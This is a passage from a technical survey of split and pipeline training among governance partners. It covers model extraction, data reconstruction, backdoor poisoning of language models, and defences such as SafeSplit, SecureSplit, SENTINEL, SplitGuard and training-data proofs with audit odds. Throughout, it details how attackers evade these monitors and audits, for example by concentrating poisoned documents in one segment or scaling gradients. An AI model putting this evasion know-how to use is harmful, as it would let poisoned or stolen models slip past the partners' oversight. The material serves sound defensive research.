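Train-ME was the best attack, or within about a point of the best, in every column, even though it made no queries to the server. The early layers of an image network do much of the conversion from pixels to useful features, so an attacker who has those layers and a few thousand labelled pictures can learn the remaining step from the labels, which give the correct output directly. A gradient gives the same information less clearly, and reflects only the server's parameters at the time it was computed.

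Train-ME is in effect model completion with a small dataset. Governance partners who have agreed on a list of training examples would usually hold far more than the 5,000 images that Li and colleagues allowed the attacker, so injected queries would add little to what they could already do. Queries matter more for a partner that contributes computing power but no data, or for one that cannot see the other partners' datasets.

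The experiments don't show whether queries save computation, and shared governance relies on extraction requiring a lot of it. With eight layers withheld, Train-ME took about five minutes on a single graphics card, SoftTrain-ME 16 minutes and GM-ME over an hour and a half. These times were short because the model was tiny. For a large language model, the main obstacle would be the time needed to train the missing layers, and none of the five attacks was designed to reduce that time.

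Models were harder to copy when their tasks were harder. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and five layers withheld, Craft-ME's copy of a fine-tuned model was 15.4% accurate, against 68.6% for the original. On ImageNet, Train-ME's copy was about ten points less accurate than the original with only two layers withheld. Protection also depended on the type of network. With five layers withheld on CIFAR-10, GM-ME's copy of MobileNet-V2 was 91.9% accurate, compared with 80.3% for its copy of VGG-11.

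Hiding the architecture would stop some attacks but not the best one. Li and colleagues gave the attacker's substitute model one layer more or fewer, or wider or narrower layers, and allowed 10,000 queries. GM-ME's accuracy fell from 66% to between 11% and 18%, while Train-ME's stayed at 90% or above.

They also tried a defence that penalises large weights in the input part to make its features less useful to the attacker. At the strongest setting, with five layers withheld, the accuracy of the attacker's copy fell from 90.2% to 76.5%, but the real model's accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 85.0%. The partners would lose nearly seven points of accuracy to widen the gap between the two models from 1.5 points to 8.5.

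Making the output part larger is a simpler defence. Li and colleagues reject it because a server that receives activations from only a few input layers can reconstruct the clients' pictures from them. Partners whose data is not secret could accept that, but the change would strengthen one side and weaken the other. *PCAT*, presented at the 32nd USENIX Security Symposium, describes an attack in which the server copies the function of the clients' part. The server follows the protocol, does not know the clients' architecture, and needs examples equal to about 0.1% to 5% of the training set. It learned still more by using saved versions of its own layers from different stages of training. If Bob held nearly all the layers, he would have little left to copy and might be able to copy it without injecting any examples.

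Li and colleagues assume that the clients never see a prediction. When they allowed predictions, existing extraction methods made accurate copies even with many layers withheld. One method copied a five-layer output part with two million queries and no real data. Partners who share a model generally want its predictions, so they can't simply block queries. But every prediction needs the other side's participation, so each side can count the queries, and two million would be hard to miss in a system with modest use.

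### Exposing other clients' training data

The attacker may want the other parties' data rather than their layers. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed how a client could use mislabelled examples to produce pictures resembling those of honest clients. The attack was set in the U-shaped layout, with an honest server and clients that take turns to train.

The attacker picks a target class, whose data other clients hold, and a dummy class that it controls. It trains a generator to make images that the shared model assigns to the target class, and alternates between two steps.

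In a poisoning step, the attacker labels its generated images with the dummy class and trains the shared model on them normally. The model learns to recognise these images as fake, while the honest clients keep training it on real images of the target class. The generator then has to produce images closer to the honest clients' data to get a high score for the target class.

In a generator step, the attacker labels the generated images with the target class and uses the returned gradient to improve the generator. If the server learned from this step, it would start to accept the fakes as the target class. The attacker can't prevent the server's update, but it computes the loss and so controls the gradient the server receives. It multiplies this gradient by ε = 0.00001. The backward pass is linear in the incoming gradient, so the server's parameter changes and the gradient it returns are also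 scaled by ε. The server's layers barely change, and the attacker divides the returned gradient by ε to restore its full size.

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 iterations with ten honest clients, on MNIST digits and on AT&T, a collection of face photographs. On both datasets, the generator produced recognisable images of the target class. Their evidence consists of sample images, and they did not measure how closely these matched real records. The attacker recovers a typical member of a class, not a copy of anyone's training example. A typical handwritten 3 reveals nothing of value, but each class in the face collection is one person, so a typical member is a likeness of that person.

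The server is the attacker in the same paper's main attack. It replaces the agreed gradient with one that steers the client's layers into a form the server can invert, then reconstructs the client's private pictures from the activations. This attack injects no examples.

Neither attack would reveal anything new to partners who have already shown each other their data. The scaling trick could still matter to them, because it would solve one of the problems that Li and colleagues met. It would let a client in a U-shaped model query the middle layers without damaging them, although other clients' training would still change those layers between queries. The client also receives the middle layers' output, which should make them easier to copy. Pasquini and colleagues did not use their method to extract layers, so this is an inference from how it works.

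### Changing the parts so that old copies no longer fit

The Unextractable Protocol Models of Long and colleagues guard against a different way to obtain the full model, in which an attacker repeatedly rejoins the pipeline under new names and copies its stages one at a time. Neighbouring stages regularly apply random matrices, which make copies from different times incompatible.

To join a copy of one stage from time t to a copy of the next from a later time t′, the attacker needs the product of all the matrices applied at that boundary in between:

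T̂ = T(t+1)·T(t+2)···T(t′)

A newcomer learns only the latest change, and a waiting period stops anyone from leaving and returning between consecutive changes. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the same weights mix the matrices from both ends of a stage, so the attacker has to collect every stage within three consecutive intervals.

If the attacker controls a share p of the machines and each of S stages has R replicas, the chance of success over T intervals is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S. With 1% of the machines, three replicas and ten stages, the chance over a million intervals is about 1 in 29,000. Without the changing matrices, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed. The calculation assumes that the protocol assigns machines at random and that most participants are honest.

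The protection adds little overhead. Long and colleagues report that with a change every 30 seconds, answering requests took 3% longer and needed 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more graphics memory. They measured this in simulations on a single machine, so the overhead might differ on a real network.

They then gave the attacker a complete set of incompatible parts and let it try to repair them with further training. The test used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and treated each layer as a separate stage. The stitched model began with a perplexity above 60,000, no better than a random one. Reducing the perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. With the type of matrix they recommend, reaching a stricter target of 17 took about 80%.

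These are the resources used by the repair methods that Long and colleagues tried, and a better method could need fewer. According to their analysis, only the matrix T̂ is missing at each boundary, and for this model it has about 4 million entries. An attacker could freeze all the copied weights and train only these matrices, a small fraction of the billion parameters. In their published tests, Long and colleagues fine-tuned the stitched weights and didn't report this variant, so it is unclear how much it would save.

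Rejoining under false names poses little danger to a small consortium with fixed members. The matrices could still help against theft, because one partner's part stolen in January would not work with another's stolen in March.

### Whether the changing matrices would stop gradient queries

Long and colleagues did not test their design against gradient queries, so the following analysis is based only on the design's mathematics.

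The matrices should offer little protection against a participant who stays at one boundary. Suppose Alice and Bob apply a change that turns her activations from (1, 2) into (−2, 1) and his parameters from (3, −1) into (1, 3). The prediction is still −2 + 3 = 1. Alice sends her two queries with labels 0 and 1, gets back the gradients (2, 6) and (0, 0), and finds that Bob now holds (1, 3). She needs nothing more, because these parameters fit her own current layer. She can also combine answers from before and after the change. Both neighbours know the matrix and are trusted to discard it, but a dishonest Alice could keep it and use it to convert her old gradients into the new form.

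The size of the missing part would hinder an attacker in a long pipeline, who holds a small share of the layers and sees gradients that have passed through all the later ones. The copies Li and colleagues made without real training data were already poor when the attacker lacked 8 of 11 layers. The other participants' training would also keep changing the model between queries. A partner in a two-party split has less to rebuild, so these obstacles would be weaker.

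Repeated inputs could be a more direct threat. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, the activations at a boundary satisfy

X(t′) = X(t)·T̂

and an attacker who recorded both can solve for T̂ if the activations are varied enough. Long and colleagues describe this attack and argue that it is impractical, because the same data would hardly ever come up twice by chance. An attacker who supplies training examples, or who can submit requests to the finished model, doesn't have to wait for chance. It could send the same texts again until they passed through a replica where it was listening. The equation needs at least as many independent rows as the activations have entries, which is 2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B, and each token supplies one row. A few pages of text might therefore be enough. The attacker would still have to occupy stages at the right times, and during training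 the ordinary weight updates would blur the answer, but in a finished model only the matrices change.

Long and colleagues also consider an attacker who forces the activations to match by sending false ones from an earlier stage. They expect the protocol to detect this attack by comparing each participant's activations with earlier ones and with those of other replicas. A genuine text sent twice would pass that comparison, because every participant would process it honestly and produce activations that look normal.

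## Detecting injection from the signals the parties exchange

Bob never receives Alice's examples, so he can look for signs of an injected one only in her activations, the changes to his own parameters and, in some layouts, the labels.

None of these signals is suspicious by itself, since a rare but genuine example can change Bob's parameters as much as a false one. Bob therefore needs a standard of normal behaviour to compare Alice's signals with. Most published defences take that standard from the other participants or examples, and assume that most of the participants are honest or most of the examples are genuine.

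### Comparing one client's turn with the others

Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit to defend U-shaped models that clients take turns training. It examines how each client changes the server's layers. The server keeps a copy of its layers after each of the last N turns, where N is the number of clients. Because a backdoor conflicts with what the model has learned from honest clients, Rieger and colleagues expected a malicious turn to change the server's layers more than an honest one, and in a different direction.

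The server gives every turn two scores. For the frequency score, it takes the change in its parameters during turn t and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. It keeps only the smoothest, low-frequency patterns:

S_t = DCT_low(B_t − B_{t−1})

B_t denotes the server's parameters after turn t. Earlier studies found that the low-frequency part changes most early in training, when a network is learning new behaviour. The server measures the distance from S_t to the same quantity for each other turn and adds up the N/2 + 1 smallest distances. Ignoring the larger distances stops an attacker from making honest turns look unusual by submitting extreme updates.

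The rotation score uses the angle between two versions of the server's parameters:

θ = arccos( B_i · B_j / (‖B_i‖ ‖B_j‖) )

For each version, the server again adds up the N/2 + 1 smallest values. The score is the change in this total from one turn to the next, divided by 2π.

A turn passes if both of its scores are among the N/2 + 1 lowest. If the newest turn fails, the server goes back through earlier turns until it finds one that passes, and restores its parameters from that turn. The next client starts from that version's first and last layers. The server does not expel the client whose turn failed, so an honest client rejected by mistake can contribute in the next round.

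This rule always rejects some turns, even if every client is honest. With ten clients, at most six of the last ten turns can pass each test, so at least four fail. That may explain why SafeSplit slightly lowers accuracy when there is no attack. After 50 rounds without one, a CIFAR-10 model reached 66.6% accuracy with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

In the main experiments, two of the ten clients were malicious. One CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and the other backdoors used a small rectangle as the trigger. All the accuracy figures below come from models under attack.

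| Dataset and trigger | Attack success without SafeSplit | Attack success with it | Clean accuracy without it | Clean accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
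| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and had a copy of the server's current parameters, which a real client would not have. These attackers trained with the loss

L = α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_evade

where L_class measures errors on the attacker's honest and poisoned data, L_evade measures how unusual the turn would look to the server, and α sets the balance between them. The attackers tried to reduce the rotation score, the frequency score, both at once, and the plain distance between old and new parameters. In every case the backdoor's success rate was 0%. When the penalty was strong the model did not learn the backdoor, and when it was weak the server detected the turn.

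Another attacker trained the backdoor only into the last layers, which the server never sees. The attack failed even without SafeSplit, but those layers were tiny, with 5,130 of about 11.2 million parameters in the standard ResNet-18 model. A governance partner with a larger share of the network might succeed.

### Filtering the activations that clients send

Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, proposed a defence that removes suspicious examples and leaves the client's other data in place. They designed it for the vertical layout. For each batch, the server joins the clients' activations into one list of numbers per example and does the following:

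1. It compresses each list to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar examples close together.
2. It expands the two numbers to the original length with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates small differences.
3. It takes the median of each coordinate across the batch. These medians form the centre, Λ.
4. It finds the smallest radius R around the centre that contains at least half of the examples.
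5. It enlarges that radius to R′ = (1 + 1/(α + σ))·R, where σ is the variance of the transformed activations and α is 1.5.
6. It trains only on the examples within R′ of the centre.

Enlarging the radius keeps many honest examples that lie outside the first radius. The radius grows by half when σ is 0.5 but by only a tenth when σ is 8.5. The filter is stricter when the activations are more scattered because Dou and colleagues expect poisoned activations to increase the scatter.

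The two transformations account for most of the defence's effect. When Dou and colleagues applied the same kind of radius to the original activations, VILLAIN still succeeded between 61% and 67% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 76% with no defence. This fits the earlier finding that VILLAIN's trigger is hard to see in the original activations.

The main tests had four clients, one of them malicious, with 1% of the activations poisoned. The table gives attack success without and with the filter.

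| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% → 6% | 92% → 2% | 73% → 4% | 77% → 6% |
| BadVFL | 47% → 4% | 70% → 3% | 46% → 9% | 43% → 3% |
| Attack designed to evade the filter | 79% → 8% | 94% → 5% | 78% → 7% | 78% → 7% |

Two further attacks fell to between 3% and 7%. Raising the poisoned share on CIFAR-10 to 10% left attack success below 10%.

Clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and in most tests it rose. In the BadVFL test on ImageNette, it rose from 64% to 75%. A filter that throws away training examples would not normally improve a model that much, particularly when only 1% of the activations were poisoned, so these gains need independent confirmation. All the comparisons are between models under attack, so they do not measure the filter's effect when every client is honest.

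The attacker who tried to evade the filter knew the centre and the radius, and used a binary search to find the strongest trigger that would keep a poisoned example inside the radius. Triggers that weak rarely worked. With three malicious clients out of eight, the attack succeeded 14% of the time on CIFAR-10. This attacker could adjust only the trigger's strength. Dou and colleagues did not test an attacker who also changes her other activations so that the poisoned ones no longer stand out, as someone in Alice's position could.

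### Two assessments of the same defence

Dou and colleagues also adapted their filter, SecureSplit, to the U-shaped layout and compared it with SafeSplit, using ten clients, two of them malicious, and the backdoor attack from the SafeSplit experiments. SafeSplit reduced attack success from 94% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 23% on MNIST. SecureSplit reduced it to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on MNIST.

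These results are much worse for SafeSplit than those of its designers, Rieger and colleagues, who reported attack success rates of 0% to 0.3% on the same two datasets. The new test comes from a paper proposing a competing defence, so it doesn't settle which defence is better, but it suggests that SafeSplit's near-perfect results depend on details of the set-up.

SecureSplit's result in this layout is also hard to interpret because Dou and colleagues do not report what share of a malicious client's data was poisoned in this comparison. A client in a U-shaped model supplies entire batches during its turn. Rieger and colleagues tested malicious clients that had poisoned between 25% and 100% of their data, so most of the examples in such a batch could be poisoned. A filter that keeps examples close to the median would then tend to keep the poisoned ones and discard the honest ones.

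Both defences depend on having more than one client, but Alice is the only client in her protocol with Bob. SafeSplit compares the turns of several clients. SecureSplit can run with as few as two, and attack success stayed below 10% in those tests, but each client supplied only part of every activation. If Alice supplies the whole activation, she determines both the centre and the radius that Bob uses to judge her. Both groups also worked with small images, so their results don't show how a text backdoor would appear in the activations of a large language model.

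### Monitoring the links of a pipeline

SENTINEL works with language models, but it is designed to catch participants who send corrupted signals. It applies to a pipeline in which several replicas of each stage process different batches. Every activation and gradient sent between stages passes through trusted machines called verifier nodes.

Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that leave its stage:

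m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·(the average activation across the replicas at step t)

With β set to 0.9, each new step contributes 10% of the average and older steps gradually lose their influence. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with β set to 0.8. It then measures how far each worker's signal is from the average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between the two sets of numbers
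- the squared distance after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of numbers that have the opposite sign
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto random directions and measures how much the resulting distributions differ

The verifier derives its thresholds from recent honest behaviour. For each distance, it finds the first quartile q₁, the median q₂ and the third quartile q₃ over the last 100 steps. It flags a worker whose distance Γ satisfies

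|Γ − q₂| ≥ k·(q₃ − q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and k is 1.5, the verifier flags any distance of 1.6 or more, or of 0.4 or less. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. The verifier immediately bans any worker that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold. It bans other workers after five violations, and removes one violation from a worker's record for every 100 clean steps.

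One corrupted activation can make all the later stages produce abnormal results. To avoid wrongly flagging the workers at those stages, the verifier that first detects the problem sends an alert to the later verifiers, which then ignore the resulting anomalies. On the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of the real one.

The main experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The first 1,000 of 5,000 steps used only honest workers so that the verifiers could set their averages and thresholds. Without verification, workers that replaced their activations with zeros raised the final validation loss from 3.82 to 11.76. *SENTINEL* reports that the verifiers caught all of these workers and that the final loss was 3.81.

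The verifiers missed every worker that reversed the signs of all or some of its gradients. These attacks did less harm, with final losses between 3.89 and 3.99. Another type of attacker knew β, kept its own running average, and sent signals that drifted slowly towards a chosen target. The verifiers detected all of these workers.

In the largest test, 176 workers trained a model with about 4 billion parameters. The verifiers identified 68.6% of the malicious workers, and 94.9% of the workers they flagged were malicious. The model's overall quality still suffered little, with a final loss of 3.714 compared with 3.668 in a run without attackers.

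That last result is less reassuring for backdoors than for sabotage. The paper gives a proof, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker who stays below a fixed threshold can move the end point of training only a limited distance. A backdoor may fit within that distance because it can leave the average loss almost unchanged. The paper lists backdoors as a separate threat and concentrates on attacks that disrupt training.

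### Why an honestly computed signal can hide a bad example

Suppose Alice feeds a poisoned document into the first stage of a pipeline and every participant then follows the protocol. The activations are exactly what the model should produce for that document, so the verifiers have no corrupted signal to find.

The verifiers might still notice a document made of several hundred random tokens, because it could produce activations far from the average. However, their thresholds must be wide enough to let through poetry, computer code and text in other languages. A poisoned document that reads like ordinary text would be harder to spot, and so would a single poisoned document in a large batch. The SENTINEL experiments did not test injected documents, so it is uncertain how often the verifiers would flag them.

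The paper's assumptions also exclude this attacker. It assumes that the first and last stages are honest, because they process the users' data and compute the loss. Those stages include the two parties best placed to inject examples, the one that feeds in the text and the one that holds the labels.

Repeating the computation would not detect Alice's poisoned document. An earlier proposal had a second worker duplicate each worker's computation. According to *SENTINEL*, this detects every corrupted signal but halves the speed of training. If both workers received the poisoned document, however, they would compute the same activations.

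In a decentralised project, the network's coordinator can run the verifiers on cheap machines alongside the software that already routes the traffic. But partners in shared governance would have to agree on who operates them. That operator would see all the activations and gradients passing between the parties, which are the signals that extraction attacks use.

### Testing the server with false labels

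A client can also test the server. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) is designed to detect the server attack that Pasquini and colleagues used to reconstruct clients' pictures. The malicious server's gradients, unlike an honest server's, do not depend on the labels.

The client therefore sends an occasional batch with random labels, about one in ten in the experiments. If the server is training on the real task, the false labels should produce larger gradients that point in a different direction. The client does not apply these gradients to its own layers.

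The client collects the gradients from false batches in a set F. It divides the gradients from ordinary batches at random between two sets, R₁ and R₂, which together form R. For any two sets, θ is the angle between their summed gradients and d is the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It then converts S to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−7S)). Suppose the false and ordinary gradients are 90° apart and differ in length by 3, while the two ordinary sets are 30° apart and differ by 1. S is then about 1.05 and the score is above 0.999. If the labels made no difference, both comparisons would give similar results, S would be close to 0, and the score would be around 0.5. Erdoğan and colleagues treated scores below 0.9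 as a sign of an attack.

A single low score can be an accident, so several decision rules were tested. The most cautious rule divided the scores into groups of five and reported an attack if most group averages were below 0.9. It detected the attack in all 100 runs on each of four image datasets, after 55% to 70% of the first epoch. Its false-alarm rate was 0% on the two simplest datasets, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100. A faster rule detected the attack within the first 12% of the epoch, before the attacker could recover much more than noise, but it wrongly flagged an honest server in 90% of the CIFAR-100 runs. The false labels had no consistent effect on the finished model's accuracy.

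The test works only if the server cannot tell which batches are false. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) exploits this weakness with an attack called SplitSpy. The malicious server secretly trains a second model on the intended task. Once that model is fairly accurate, the server can recognize a batch of random labels because so many of them differ from the model's predictions. It can then treat those batches differently and avoid detection.

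SplitGuard is a way for Alice, the client, to check Bob, the server, so it would not help Bob find examples that Alice injected. Like an attacker, the client inserts mislabelled examples without telling the server, and an honest server trains its layers on them. Governance partners could permit these tests, but the party running them would depart from any agreed list of training examples, and a dishonest party could later describe its poisoned examples as tests.

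### Two or three partners have no reliable majority

SafeSplit can tolerate at most N/2 − 1 attackers among N clients. That means four attackers among ten clients, one among four, and none among two or three.

This follows from the decision rule. The server accepts the turns with the N/2 + 1 lowest scores, rounded down, which means both turns when there are two clients and two of the three when there are three. If two of three clients collude and train on similar poisoned data, their turns will resemble each other and the honest client's will differ. The server would then tend to reject the honest turn and restore a version that the colluding clients had trained. Rieger and colleagues did not test this case because it breaks their assumption, but it could easily arise in a three-member consortium. If one of the three members also ran the server, only two clients would remain, and the server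 would accept every turn.

SENTINEL requires fewer than half of the replicas of each stage to be malicious. As the comparison of layouts showed, partners who each want a veto must hold a stage that nobody else holds. Each stage then has only one replica, so a single malicious holder violates SENTINEL's requirement. The verifier would have only that holder's earlier signals for comparison, and an attacker could shift their average gradually. The verifiers did catch a drifting attack, but honest replicas made up most of the average in that test, so the result does not show whether they would catch one when a stage has a single replica.

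Adding replicas at random is an expensive way to obtain a majority. With p stages, d replicas of each and b malicious workers in total, *SENTINEL* proves that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

b ≤ dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages, a quarter of the workers malicious and a probability of 99%, this condition requires about 60 replicas of each stage. The experiments mostly used 8 replicas and fixed the number of attackers in each stage in advance. Fewer than 60 might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum, but a few governing institutions would still fall far short.

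SecureSplit is less exposed to this problem because it needs a majority of honest examples rather than honest parties. In the language-model experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker can easily leave most of the examples clean. That majority would then exist even with two parties, although if Alice supplied all the activations, she could still choose what counts as normal.

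Relying on a majority can also penalise an honest partner. Institutions may share a model because they have different data. If only one contributes medical records, or text in a particular language, its examples will look unusual to the rest. In a dispute between two partners, the signals might show that their data pull the model in different directions, but not which of them is acting in bad faith.

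The partners could replace the majority with a joint baseline. They could inspect a set of examples together, train on it under joint supervision, and use the resulting activations and parameter changes as the standard for later training, much as SENTINEL begins with a period of honest work. This would help two parties notice sabotage or a sudden change in the data. It would do much less against poisoned examples that produce ordinary-looking signals. To detect those, the partners would need to check which examples the training used, by replaying parts of it or using cryptographic proofs.

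## Proving which examples the training run used

An agreed list of training examples protects the partners only if they can check that the training run followed it. A proof of training data is a protocol that lets a trainer show a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The verifier may replay parts of the run, check a cryptographic proof of every step, or rely on hardware that certifies the program it runs. Replay and cryptographic proofs both start with a commitment.

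### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, published in advance. The trainer computes it with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. After Alice publishes the fingerprint of her training data, she can't swap in other data without causing a mismatch. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, although anyone who guessed a short example exactly could confirm the guess. Adding a secret random number to each example before hashing it prevents this.

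A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets Alice prove that one example is on the list without showing the others. Suppose she has four examples. She hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. She hashes these two together to get the root, which she publishes. To prove that the third example is on the list, she reveals it along with h₄ and h₁₂, and Bob recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one. For a billion examples, she would need to reveal only about 30 hashes.

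Partners can use hashes to commit to saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the whole training run, and both sides build a hash tree of their checkpoints. If the root hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. The method works only if honest runs produce identical numbers, so the trainer has to control rounding differences between chips.

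A commitment fixes what Alice claims to have used, but she could publish the root of an innocent dataset and train on another.

### The training transcript and its random seed

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests of whether the weights came from the claimed dataset. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints from throughout the run. The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

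A trainer could otherwise invent a transcript by working backward from the finished weights. It could claim that training began from "random" weights that were in fact close to the final ones, or make up examples whose gradients lead towards them. To prevent this, the starting weights and the order of the examples both come from a seed that depends on the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r )

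Here H is the hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit random number that the trainer chooses. Changing one bit of any example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer therefore has to choose every example before it knows what the weights will be when that example is used.

The seed r also limits the reordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues. The trainer could still try many of the 4.3 billion possible values of r, so the governance partners would need to generate r together after they have committed to the data.

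The method requires the dataset to be complete before training begins. If data arrives in large instalments, the trainer can make a new seed for each one. Choi and colleagues state that the protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the examples depend on what the model does during training.

### Replay and temporary overfitting

The most direct test is to replay a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed examples, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two will rarely match exactly because of rounding differences. To measure the error, the verifier divides the distance between them by the average distance the original and replayed weights moved during the segment. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts errors below a chosen tolerance.

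Replaying every segment would cost as much as the original training, so a cheaper test has to cover the rest. Choi and colleagues based theirs on temporary overfitting. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measured it as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on example d)

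for the checkpoint W. In an honest run, M tends to jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. A made-up checkpoint lacks this pattern.

The jump also helps the verifier estimate how many listed examples the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the jump size that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Suppose that 1% of the examples the model trained on also fall below it. If the trainer skipped half the segment, the expected share of the segment's listed examples below that size is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Dividing this by the held-out share of 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the fraction skipped. If the trainer had skipped nothing, the estimate would be 0.1.

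### How well the tests find omitted and added data

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with 18 checkpoints. The overfitting test needed only 1% of the examples in each segment to distinguish honestly reported segments from those in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. At that sampling rate, the overfitting and seed checks together used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any replay. The overfitting pattern was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training.

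An injection attack adds data, and added data is harder to find because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorised an example the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, either an extra 50% of ordinary web text or an extra 5% of computer code, the overfitting test showed nothing unusual. The addition was still detectable because the weights moved unusually far during that segment and a replay ended with different weights.

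Those are large amounts for a backdoor. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish with 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of one segment. These would all fit in a single batch of the GPT-2 run. An attacker could also remove as much listed data as it added, which would suppress the unusual movement of the weights.

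Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not address small additions to the training data and cannot detect inserted backdoors. They expect any verification method that uses much less compute than training to miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples.

### The odds of a random audit

Suppose a replay always reveals hidden examples in the segment it covers. The verifier's problem is then to pick the right segments. If a fraction f of the segments hides unlogged examples and the verifier replays k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

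1 − (1 − f)^k

With 100 replays, the chance is 63% if 1% of segments are affected but only 9.5% if 0.1% are. To reach 95%, the verifier would need 299 replays in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is a good approximation when the run has many more segments than the verifier replays.

An attacker is less likely to be caught if it puts all its examples in one segment. If the run has 10,000 segments and the verifier replays 100, the chance of catching the attacker is 1%. Spreading 250 poisoned documents over 250 segments would raise the chance to 92%, again assuming that a replay can reveal a single document. But concentrating the examples makes the change within that one segment larger, so a test that measures weight movement across every segment may detect it. The backdoor may also be weaker, since Souly and colleagues had most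 success with evenly spread examples.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested these odds on small networks of up to 500,000 parameters. Some of the simulated cheats skipped a tenth of the training and invented that part of the record. With ten replays, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs will pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. The replays caught every run in which at least a tenth of the training data was false, because the false data affected every segment. By the paper's calculation, they would have caught a cheat confined to one segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

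The verifier must choose segments with randomness that appears only after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints. Storing every checkpoint until the end takes a lot of space, so Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit after each pass through the data, keep the segments chosen for replay and delete the rest. But once all k segments have been chosen, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining training. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection instead, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones.

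Financial penalties can partly compensate for poor odds. In Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, the trainer pays a deposit and loses part of it if an audit fails. Let p be the chance of detection, η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer, and V the value of a successful backdoor to the attacker. If cheating saves no computing costs, honesty pays better when

(p − η)(reward + penalty) > (1 − p)V

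With η at 0.5%, the reward and penalty together must exceed about 0.6 times V if the detection rate is 63%, and 198 times V if it is 1%. A governance partner might value control over a shared model far more than any deposit it could be asked to pay.

### Telling an attack from rounding error

The audit formula assumes that replaying the right segment exposes the attack, but a small enough change can fit within the tolerance for rounding error. Su and colleagues tried to narrow that tolerance. They compared the gradients at the end of the segment instead of measuring one distance between two sets of weights. They looked at the whole distribution of differences because a single average can hide a large change in a few parameters. They set limits on these differences by first replaying a short honest run on ten kinds of graphics processor.

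In tests on image and language models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the method detected skipped batches, outdated gradients, reduced numerical precision and altered data. Another test used an attacker who knew the limits and changed the gradients as much as possible without exceeding them. None of these attacks changed the model's behaviour as the attacker intended. The tests of Choi and colleagues and two other earlier methods each failed in at least one setting. The system increased the computation needed for training by 14.3%.

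This lets a verifier learn more from a segment but does not make it more likely to choose the right one. OVIG also relies on a committee with an honest majority and gives that committee the training data. It does not cover deviations too small to affect the gradients noticeably, or attacks on the optimizer's stored state, the running averages that many training methods use to set the size of each step.

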